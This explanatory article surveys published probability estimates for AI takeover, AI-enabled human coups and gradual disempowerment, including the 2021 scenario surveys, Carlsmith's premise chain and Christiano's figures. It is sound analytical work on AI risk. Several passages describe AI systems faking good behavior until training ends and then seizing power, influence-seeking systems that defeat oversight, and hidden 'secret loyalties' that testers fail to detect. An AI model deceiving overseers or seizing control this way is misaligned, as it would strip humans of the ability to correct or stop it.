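# Probability estimates for AI takeover, AI-enabled human power grabs and outcomes no one controls

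## The three outcomes and how to read a probability for each

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, philosophers and forecasters have estimated the probability that AI will cause one, and most publish a single number. Since 2021 a smaller group has published divided estimates, which give separate probabilities to different kinds of AI catastrophe. Some of these distinguish catastrophes by whether AI systems, a person or small group using AI, or no one ends up in control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales names the same three ways humanity could lose power.

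### The three outcomes

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. The usual explanation starts with misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so a misaligned system might have reason to acquire them. Developers try to detect and penalize bad behavior during training, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a clever enough system could fake good behavior until training is over and gain power later. For example, thousands of copies of such a system could come to run power grids, factories and weapons after years of good conduct, then stop taking orders, with nobody able to shut them down.

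In an AI-enabled human takeover, or power grab, a person or small group uses AI to gain illegitimate and lasting control over a country or the world. The research organization Forethought has studied one form, the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a state. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares such a coup with an AI takeover. Both begin with superhuman AI, but in an AI takeover the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in a coup it seizes power for the small group that controls it.

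The short story that closes *AI-enabled coups* shows how this might happen. Nathan Reeves, a fictional official, heads a US government AI project in 2030 and gradually replaces its human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He orders them to give every later system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, and outside testers fail to find it. The military deploys drones and tanks that run on these systems. Reeves eventually has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Nothing in the story malfunctions, and Reeves can seize power without the soldiers and officials whom coup leaders have always needed and who might refuse to help.

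In the third outcome, humanity permanently loses influence over its future although no AI system or human group has seized control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state. In one of its examples, citizens still vote and politicians still hold office, but the politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, although nobody planned it.

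### What p(doom) leaves out

People who work on AI risk often ask each other for their "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, listed answers of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some people who give such figures mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objects that these events could have very different probabilities and that people who disagree about one may agree about another.

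A single probability shows whether someone thinks the danger is negligible or likely, but not what they think would cause it, and the possible causes can be close to opposites. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents them as a dilemma. A misaligned AI might take power from everyone, while a fully aligned AI, which by definition pursues human goals, could give the humans who control it more power than anyone can safely have.

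Two researchers could both say 20% when one is thinking almost exclusively about AI takeover and the other is thinking about power grabs. If a new method made AI systems follow instructions reliably, the first would probably lower the estimate. The second may well leave it unchanged or even raise it, because an obedient AI workforce would help someone carry out a coup.

### Where the borders blur

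An AI system might use a human leader as a front. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one participant described a coup after which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, but keep the human leader for the time being because he is useful in international politics. The leader believes he is in charge. The participant left open whether this counts as a human takeover or an AI takeover, and two careful forecasters could classify it differently while expecting the same events.

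A dictator might also hold real power for some years before his AI systems take it from him, in which case both a power grab and an AI takeover happen. One argument in the same discussion suggests that this sequence is fairly likely. A coup leader has to trust AI systems to carry out the plan, and he cannot easily have people check them because most people would oppose the coup. But if the AI systems had the chance to keep power and handed it back to the leader, that is some evidence that they are aligned with him, which makes a later takeover less likely.

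In the slowest case, a ruler loses control to his own AI systems without any of them rebelling. He signs what they draft, then stops reading it, and after some years could not run the country without them. This begins as a power grab and ends much like the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which citizens and even politicians have gradually lost influence over high-level decisions. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control, but a forecaster who counts both as "humans lose control" does not distinguish them.

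One way to classify such cases is by who holds control at the point of no return, the moment after which humans can no longer stop the outcome. The front man's coup is then an AI takeover, because the AI systems were already in control. The test works less well for the dictator whose AI later turns on him. On the day of his coup, the public can no longer stop him, but he can perhaps still switch off his AI, so the answer depends on whether "humans" means the public or includes the dictator. A forecaster who instead goes by who holds power in the end would classify some of these futures differently.

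### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AI takeover, and a 10% chance of a power grab given that no AI takeover happens. The 10% is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing assuming another is true, so it cannot be compared directly with the 30%.

Think of a hundred possible futures. AI systems take over in 30 of them. The 10% applies only to the other 70, and a tenth of 70 is 7. The unconditional probability of a power grab, the one that assumes nothing, is therefore 7%:

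0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

The remaining 63 futures include the good ones, those in which no one is in control, and those with any other disaster the forecaster did not list. The 63% is therefore not the chance that things go well.

The conversion matters when comparing how likely the two outcomes are. Dividing 30 by 10 suggests that AI takeover is three times as likely as a power grab, but dividing 30 by 7 makes it a little over four times as likely.

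The 7% also depends on assuming that no future with an AI takeover contains a power grab. If a human dictator seized power before his AI turned on him in 6 of the 30 AI takeover futures, then a power grab happens in 13 futures out of 100, and AI takeover still happens in 30. Adding the two gives 43, which is too many because it counts those 6 futures twice. Some kind of takeover still happens in 37, and the remainder is still 63.

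### What must match before two figures can be compared

The first thing to check about a probability is what it assumes. An estimate for a power grab may assume no AI takeover, and many forecasters assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can. If a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20% chance given AGI, and AGI a 50% chance, the unconditional risk of catastrophe from AGI is 10%.

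Estimates can also depend on what experts assume society will do in response. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. With business as usual, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm to 18 of the 24. When the same experts assumed pragmatic safety measures, only five stayed above 10%.

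Time horizons differ just as much. Saeri and colleagues asked about the next five years, other surveys ask about the period to 2100, and some people's p(doom) covers any point in the future. The probability that something happens by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. Someone who thinks today's methods will never produce AGI, but that AGI would be hard to align, can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

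The probability of a power grab also depends on how much territory is seized. Davidson and colleagues focus on the seizure of one country, and add that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to stage a coup first in the country that leads in AI. A coup that never spreads beyond its borders counts only toward "a small group seizes a state", so that probability should normally be higher than the one for "a small group seizes the world". AI takeover estimates mostly concern humanity as a whole, so they differ in scale from estimates for a coup in a single country.

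The severity of the outcome may be the easiest thing to overlook. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans lose their influence over the course of civilization, and distinguishes it from extinction. Each makes the other more likely, but people could live on for a long time under AI systems that make every important decision. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys four broad approaches to defining existential catastrophe, and only one equates it with extinction. Ordinary usage is also unsettled. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a very small forum poll, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

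Thresholds can also be far lower than either of these. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm within five years from AI with dangerous capabilities. The same paper cites an earlier tournament in which forecasters gave roughly a 3% probability of human extinction from AI this century. The first estimate is higher, despite covering a much shorter period, because "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction.

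The choice of average can change a summary of many people's answers severalfold. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Very high answers raise the mean, but the median is the middle answer, so it stays the same however high they are. The answers in this survey ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

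Medians are also a problem when an estimate is divided among outcomes, because the medians of the parts may not add up to the median of the total. For example, if three people give AI takeover 1%, 9% and 2%, and give a power grab 9%, 1% and 2%, the median for each outcome is 2%. Those medians add up to 4%, but the median of the three people's combined estimates is 10%.

Two surveys may not be comparable even if they report the same kind of average and use nearly the same wording. The organizers of a public event at Harvard adapted the researchers' question for their audience and got a mean of 50.5% before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to an audience that had chosen to attend. The organizers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and had people tick a range instead of filling in a blank, and AI had advanced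 for more than two years between the surveys.

Finally, the categories may overlap. Eighteen risks at 10% or more add up to at least 180%, so the categories that Saeri and colleagues used can't all be mutually exclusive. They note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under dangerous capabilities and also under weapons and cyberattacks. Their dangerous-capabilities category includes harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and plain failure. That is reasonable for deciding which risks need attention, but readers can't derive a probability of AI takeover from it.

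### Judgments without a track record

All of these numbers are personal judgments, and multiplying 70% by 10% correctly does not make either figure more accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom) and no historical data to calculate it from. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports.

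Discussion has not brought the guesses much closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament that paired specialists with superforecasters, generalists who have done unusually well at predicting world events. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists started out more worried, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

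In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions that had come due on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk, so it doesn't help much in deciding whose risk estimates to trust. The specialists did predict AI progress better. They had given an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the superforecasters had given 2.3%. But better predictions about the speed of AI progress are weak evidence about who would control the result.

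## 2021: safety researchers divide AI catastrophe among scenarios

In the 2010s, researchers surveyed experts on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, but not on what kind to expect. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett made an early attempt to find out in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at organizations that work on AI safety and governance, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied. The respondents had chosen to work on AI risk, unlike most of the machine learning researchers who answered surveys in 2022 and 2023, so their answers don't represent the views of AI researchers as a whole.

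The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original scenarios for an AI catastrophe. Critics had since attacked those scenarios, and most newer alternatives existed only as blog posts. Clarke and colleagues wanted to know which scenarios leading researchers found plausible, partly to help others decide which to study further.

Respondents were asked to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and to estimate how likely it was that each scenario was the one that occurred. Their answers therefore give each scenario's share of the risk but don't measure the total risk. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the unpublished full paper in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) and put the median estimate for any AI catastrophe at about 10%.

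### The scenarios

The questionnaire described five scenarios and added a catch-all:

- "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what we value.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like": training accidentally produces multiple AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
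- Part 1 of "What failure looks like": AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals humans care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future. Cases that also involve "Superintelligence" or part 2 don't count.
- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes an existential catastrophe that would not have happened without them. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear weapons.
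- Misuse: one or more actors intentionally misuse AI and cause an existential catastrophe, other than in a war that would not have occurred without AI.
- Other scenarios.

The two middle scenarios come from *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later published his own probabilities. In it, he argued against the usual picture of a malicious AI that catches its creators by surprise.

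Part 1, which Christiano describes as "going out with a whimper", starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Police departments want less crime, for example, but they can only count reported crime. An AI system that learns to lower the count may suppress complaints and hide police failures. Similar systems raise company profits by manipulating customers, or help politicians look as if they are solving problems. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually society becomes too complex to do this without AI systems that also pursue measurable goals. Many people get richer in the meantime, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

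Part 2 is called "going out with a bang". Training tries an enormous number of systems and keeps those that perform well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence, so high scores don't distinguish it from a system that does what people intended. It behaves well while humans could still recover from its failure. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures in automated systems, and humans cannot regain control. Christiano also allows for a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

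He sees no clear boundary between the parts. The influence-seeking systems of part 2 emerge in the world described in part 1, and an observer might not be able to tell a system whose measure has broken down from one that was never pursuing it.

### No favorite among the scenarios

The median share was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were between 15% and 18% for the five, and 25% for "other scenarios". The medians add up to at most 82.5%, and the means to slightly more than 100%. The means may exceed 100% because each comes from a somewhat different group of respondents. Clarke mentioned in the comments that respondents were instructed not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

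Although the scenarios nearly tied, the typical researcher did not think them equally likely. Almost all respondents (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

Respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random and 6 meant being as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die roll.

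Alexander found that people in government and policy work were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, while people in technical work were slightly more concerned about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He put the difference at something like 15% versus 10%. He was also surprised that war and misuse didn't rank higher, since people could do terrible things with AI before the more speculative scenarios had time to begin. But most wars and terrorist attacks, however early they came, would not be destructive enough to count as existential catastrophes.

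Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", the oldest scenario. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may still have found a sudden takeover by a single system just as plausible, but decided that something else would probably happen first. Any set of shares has this problem, because one can rise only if another falls. A researcher who became more worried about war would have to lower the share of some other scenario, even with no new reason to think that scenario less dangerous.

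### Who ends up in control

Clarke and colleagues group "Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like" as scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future. The median respondent gave the three a combined 50%. Part 1 does not fit easily under AI takeover, so the 50% is not clearly an estimate for AI takeover alone.

In part 1 no AI system seizes power. A great many systems each pursue a narrow goal, and humans lose "some influence" where part 2 has them lose all of it. This is close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described six years later. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, points out that part 1 does not have AI systems directly causing extinction, so it is an existential catastrophe only if humanity gets permanently stuck. Clarke gives five reasons why it might:

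- Companies and governments that refuse to use the systems fall behind those that do.
- The people who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
- It is unclear for a long time whether the change is bad, because most measures of welfare are rising.
- Society comes to depend on the systems and cannot function without them.
- The systems themselves resist correction.

Clarke compares this with the British colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British at first made the Māori better off. The Māori gradually lost control, and the British eventually turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. How the AI scenario should be classified depends on whether it has a similar last stage. If competition and dependence are enough to keep humanity stuck, no one is in control, but if humanity is stuck because AI systems actively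 block every attempt at repair, the result looks much more like a slow AI takeover. The questionnaire did not distinguish between these cases.

The means for "Superintelligence" and part 2 add up to between 30% and 36%, and part 1 adds 15% to 18%. If part 1 is counted as an outcome with no one in control, up to a third of the apparent concern about AI takeover seems to have been about something else. These figures are rough because the means may come from different groups.

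The questionnaire had no separate scenario for power grabs. The closest was misuse, for which it referred respondents to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In it, Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, worried about AI as a tool of "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions". That category includes both a president who uses AI to rule forever and a terrorist who kills everyone with an engineered virus, although only the president would end up in control. Alexander's summary of the misuse scenario also combines terrorists with superweapons, a dictatorship that can crush all dissent, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy.

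Some power grabs would not have counted as misuse. If a government used AI to start and win a war of world conquest that would not have happened without AI, the case would count as war under the survey's wording. Other power grabs went under "other scenarios". Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, read all the descriptions that respondents had written there. Several concerned failures of automated infrastructure or a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities, which are closer to outcomes no one controls. But some described AI making the world too stable, leaving it stuck in an extremely bad state, and Martin created a separate category for totalitarianism partly to include them.

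A reader therefore can't work out a probability for power grabs from the results. Power grabs could be spread across misuse, war and "other scenarios", whose means add up to more than half of the total, and the published figures don't show how much of that share involves a person or small group in control.

For war, the questionnaire cited Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), which already contained a list that would have worked better. It names four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Two are war between great powers and misaligned AI. The third is "robust totalitarianism", in which power shifts from the public to elites, especially leaders. The fourth is an erosion of values through competition, in which everyone has to keep sacrificing what they care about to keep up. The last two correspond fairly well to a power grab and to no one being in control. Clarke and colleagues chose their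 five scenarios because earlier discussions of AI risk had featured them most, which may show how little attention power grabs were getting as a separate danger.

### Overlaps and a very broad definition

Clarke and colleagues say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. In the comments, Schuett called the results "signposts" and acknowledged that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. For example, a war between states is one of the shocks that might set off the final collapse in Christiano's part 2, so a respondent who imagined such a future could reasonably have put it under part 2 or under war.

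*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined an AI catastrophe as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader imagined a world without AGI in which a nuclear war in 2050 destroys humanity's future. If an aligned AGI would have prevented the war, this technically counts as an AI catastrophe. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made that clear in the instructions. Another reader objected to combining the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, since the remedies are opposites. The authors thought the combination was reasonable because different decisions about AI could have prevented the catastrophe in both cases.

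The objection has some force for anyone who wants to know who ends up in control. The nuclear war of 2050 doesn't fit the war scenario, which requires that developments in AI made the war worse, so it would have to go under "other scenarios". Part of that category's share, the largest of any, may therefore come from futures in which AI plays no role. It is unknown how many respondents read the definition that broadly.

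One reader tried to derive priorities from the shares and concluded that work on cooperation would be only about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and each scenario did not simply match one field of work. Better cooperation, for example, could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

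### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed a similar population about causes instead of scenarios. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies from about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Two questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been, the first because humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research, and the second because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

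Unlike the shares that Clarke and colleagues collected, these probabilities don't assume that a catastrophe happens. They are also much higher than the earlier survey would suggest. Someone who gave its median answers, a 10% chance of any AI catastrophe and a 50% share for misaligned AI, would put the risk from misaligned AI at 5%. The median in Bensinger's survey for roughly the same risk was 30%. Bensinger suggests that a recent forum debate, or knowing that he was worried, may have influenced some respondents. MIRI staff, who tended to be very worried, also made up five of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey.

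The two questions overlap too much for their answers to be added together, but the gap between a respondent's answers can be informative. One person gave 20% to the question about too little research and 90% to the one about AI systems departing from their deployers' intentions, because they thought preventing a catastrophe would take far more than technical research. Small differences in interpretation also affected the answers. A respondent who gave 50% to the question about intentions would have given about 15% on a narrower reading.

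Neither question asked who would end up in control. The one about intentions leaves out most power grabs, since those rely on AI systems that obey. One respondent pointed out that deployers' intentions might be bad for the world, so disobedient AI could improve the future. It is less clear whether the question about research leaves out power grabs. Bensinger asked people to compare the actual future with one in which humanity had made a gigantic research effort, and one respondent thought such an effort might produce "robust resistance to authoritarianism". That person's 10% therefore includes some risk of dictatorship, while other respondents may have been thinking only of misaligned AI.

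## 2021 to 2023: two researchers show their working

The safety researchers surveyed in 2021 estimated each scenario's share of the risk but mostly didn't explain their reasons. Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained every number in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a long report he made public in April of that year. He split one story of AI takeover into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. Two years later, Paul Christiano published a short list of his own probabilities with much less explanation. His list also covered catastrophes in which AI does not take over.

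### Six premises, multiplied

Carlsmith's scenario involves "APS" systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some, but not necessarily all, tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what it could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith set the deadline at 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live long enough to see whether he was right.

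Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
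| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for building APS systems at all is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He did not defend it in the report and encouraged readers to substitute their own. If progress since 2021 has made that premise certain, the other five multiply to about 8%. He put strong incentives to build APS systems at 80% rather than higher because collections of narrow, specialized systems might do most of the work without any of them planning in the relevant sense.

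Carlsmith found the relative difficulty of building safe systems much harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to make an AI system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit those. Testing should expose many dangerous systems, and companies have to worry about liability and public anger. On the other hand, a system might pretend to be safe, or a company might release one it has doubts about because its competitors are less careful.

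A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond, though he was pessimistic about international cooperation, citing climate change. He thought humanity had a better than even chance of recovering even after damage on that scale. He suggested that governments might ban some kinds of automated system, much as accidents led countries like the US to cut back on nuclear power. He admitted he had not thought very much about the final 95%.

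He asked readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". Using low-end and high-end values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to above 10%, without new figures for the premises. Reaching 10% by changing only the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of humanity would have meant raising that step from 40% to about 78%, though smaller increases in several premises would have had the same effect.

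### Why a human power grab does not count

Every catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain involves AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. The 5% therefore does not cover a coup like that of Nathan Reeves, the fictional official who seizes the US government with AI that answers only to him. His AI systems gain power exactly as he intended, so the coup does not satisfy the fourth premise, however long he rules. Carlsmith also explicitly excludes such cases in a footnote about AI systems that "empower human actors in the wrong ways".

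The other 95% therefore includes futures in which a dictator uses obedient AI to rule forever, along with wars, good futures and futures without APS systems.

The 5% includes cases where a human leader is only a front for AI systems, because Carlsmith lists backing particular politicians, dictators or terrorists among the ways a misaligned system might gain influence. These cases count as AI takeover here. One system doesn't have to defeat all the others, either. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules the world. Misaligned systems might even get most of their power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services, so the estimate includes some slow losses of control, as long as AI systems are seeking the power they gain. It excludes outcomes in which AI replaces people because it is cheaper and no system seeks power.

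### Does a long chain push the answer down?

Nate Soares of MIRI, who is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of premises tends to produce low numbers. He points out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will put each premise somewhere around 50%. Six premises at 50% multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three multiply to 1 in 8, or 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of premises.

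He also thinks people underestimate how strongly the premises are connected. If the first few turn out to be true, there is probably a common cause that makes the later ones much more likely too. He doubts, for example, that many AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If so, the world would rarely get an expensive warning before the catastrophe. Carlsmith was sympathetic and replied that he had been thinking about revising his 40% for that step.

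He had anticipated the general objection, and his appendix contains a version with only three premises:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.05

The three factors are the chance that APS systems become possible, the chance that safe ones are much harder to build, and the chance that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. If the number of premises had determined Carlsmith's estimate, cutting them from six to three should have raised it considerably. The two estimates agreed, but this is weak evidence because Carlsmith was already used to his six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias.

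His better reply is that some predictions do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it would be a mistake to judge this as a single event and give it a sizeable probability. Carlsmith thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least three separate parts: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail at it. Someone who estimates the total probability directly can easily forget how much has to happen.

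Other people's answers to the same six premises suggest that the chain does not force a low result. Soares got about 69%. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, filled in the numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. Soares got 77% with the three-premise version, so the longer chain may have lowered his estimate by eight percentage points. He had warned about this kind of drift, but it is small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. That gap comes mainly from disagreements about alignment, the speed of AI progress and how well society would respond.

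Soares's next objection is harder to answer. Carlsmith also worded his premises positively, to check whether people reacted differently to good news, but in that version humanity is safe if any one of them holds. Soares suggests writing a chain for survival instead. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three held. That is true, but a catastrophe could also happen even if not all six of his own premises held, for instance if someone released a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive to do so.

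He acknowledged this in the report, where he called his result a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought the question should be how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that asking only how it might avoid catastrophe could bias everyone's estimates downward.

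If a forecaster multiplies six factors to estimate the probability of AI takeover but only one or two for a human power grab, part of the difference between the results may come from the number of steps. Tom Davidson's 2025 estimate for human power grabs, for example, has two steps.

Later writers kept using chains like Carlsmith's. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined the evidence for a closely related list of claims. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, instead used eleven reasons for thinking doom will not happen, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", on the principle that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one. In a follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), Robins multiplied the chances that the reasons fail and got 42.22%, then gave 60% of the weight to a median superforecaster estimate of 0.88%, which lowered the result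 to 17.42%. A year earlier the chain had given about 37.5%, but much larger adjustments had reduced it to around 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from changes to the adjustments rather than to the premises. One of the eleven reasons is that people will enjoy peace once they have solved alignment. But misuse of aligned AI would be a separate route to catastrophe, and a chain in which every reason has to fail cannot represent it properly.

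### Christiano's 22%, 20% and 46%

Christiano added up different outcomes instead of multiplying steps. He wrote his 2023 post because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and the answer depended on what they meant. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces his list, which has three totals:

- **AI takeover, 22%.** This consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter AI that those systems build.
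- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, 20%.** Takeover causes 11% and other events cause 9%. "Powerful" means capable enough to make human labor obsolete.
- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years, 46%.** This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for everything else.

The totals overlap, so adding them together would be wrong. Out of a hundred futures, his figures imply roughly the following:

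| What happens | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die within ten years | 11 |
| AI takes over and most humans survive those ten years | 11 |
| Most humans die for some other reason | 9 |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future in another way | 15 |
| None of these | 54 |

In half of the AI takeovers, then, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. The table places all of the takeover risk within those ten years. Christiano's list did not separate takeovers in that period from later ones, but he told a reader that almost all of the risk falls within it.

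Christiano's 46% includes 22% for AI takeover, which leaves 24%, slightly more than half of the total, for other outcomes. Someone who heard only "46%" and took it as his estimate for AI takeover would have more than doubled his actual figure.

### What the other 24% contains

Christiano's examples for the 9% are more destructive war and terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or during the rapid change that follows. His examples for the 15% are humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. He did not break down either figure further.

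The 24% can't serve as an estimate for power grabs because these examples, like the misuse scenario in the 2021 survey, differ widely in who ends up in control. If people drive themselves crazy, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI, no one may be in charge. An unwise commitment could be a treaty that a democratic world government signs and can never undo. A permanent dystopia sounds most like a human power grab, but a society could also get stuck in one without a dictator.

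The 24% is an upper limit on the chance that a person or group permanently ruins humanity's future within the ten years and AI never takes over. It is not a reliable upper limit on AI-enabled power grabs in general, because it probably leaves out dictators who later lose power to their own AI and coups that never spread beyond one country.

Of Christiano's estimates, only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build had much to do with his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that. He had thought about the other questions "a bit in passing". He warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another, and suggested treating the numbers as having half a significant figure. Adding up the probabilities of separate outcomes can also bias the total upwards, the opposite direction to Carlsmith's bias, because someone reluctant to put any outcome near zero will get a higher total the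 more outcomes they list.

### Christiano's figures in 2026

Christiano's 2023 estimates took into account the efforts people would realistically make to prevent a takeover. He put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at 15%, and said it would be about 50% without those efforts. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on September 9, gave estimates for much shorter periods. He put the risk that rapidly accelerating AI leads to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and added that the numbers did not come from a model.

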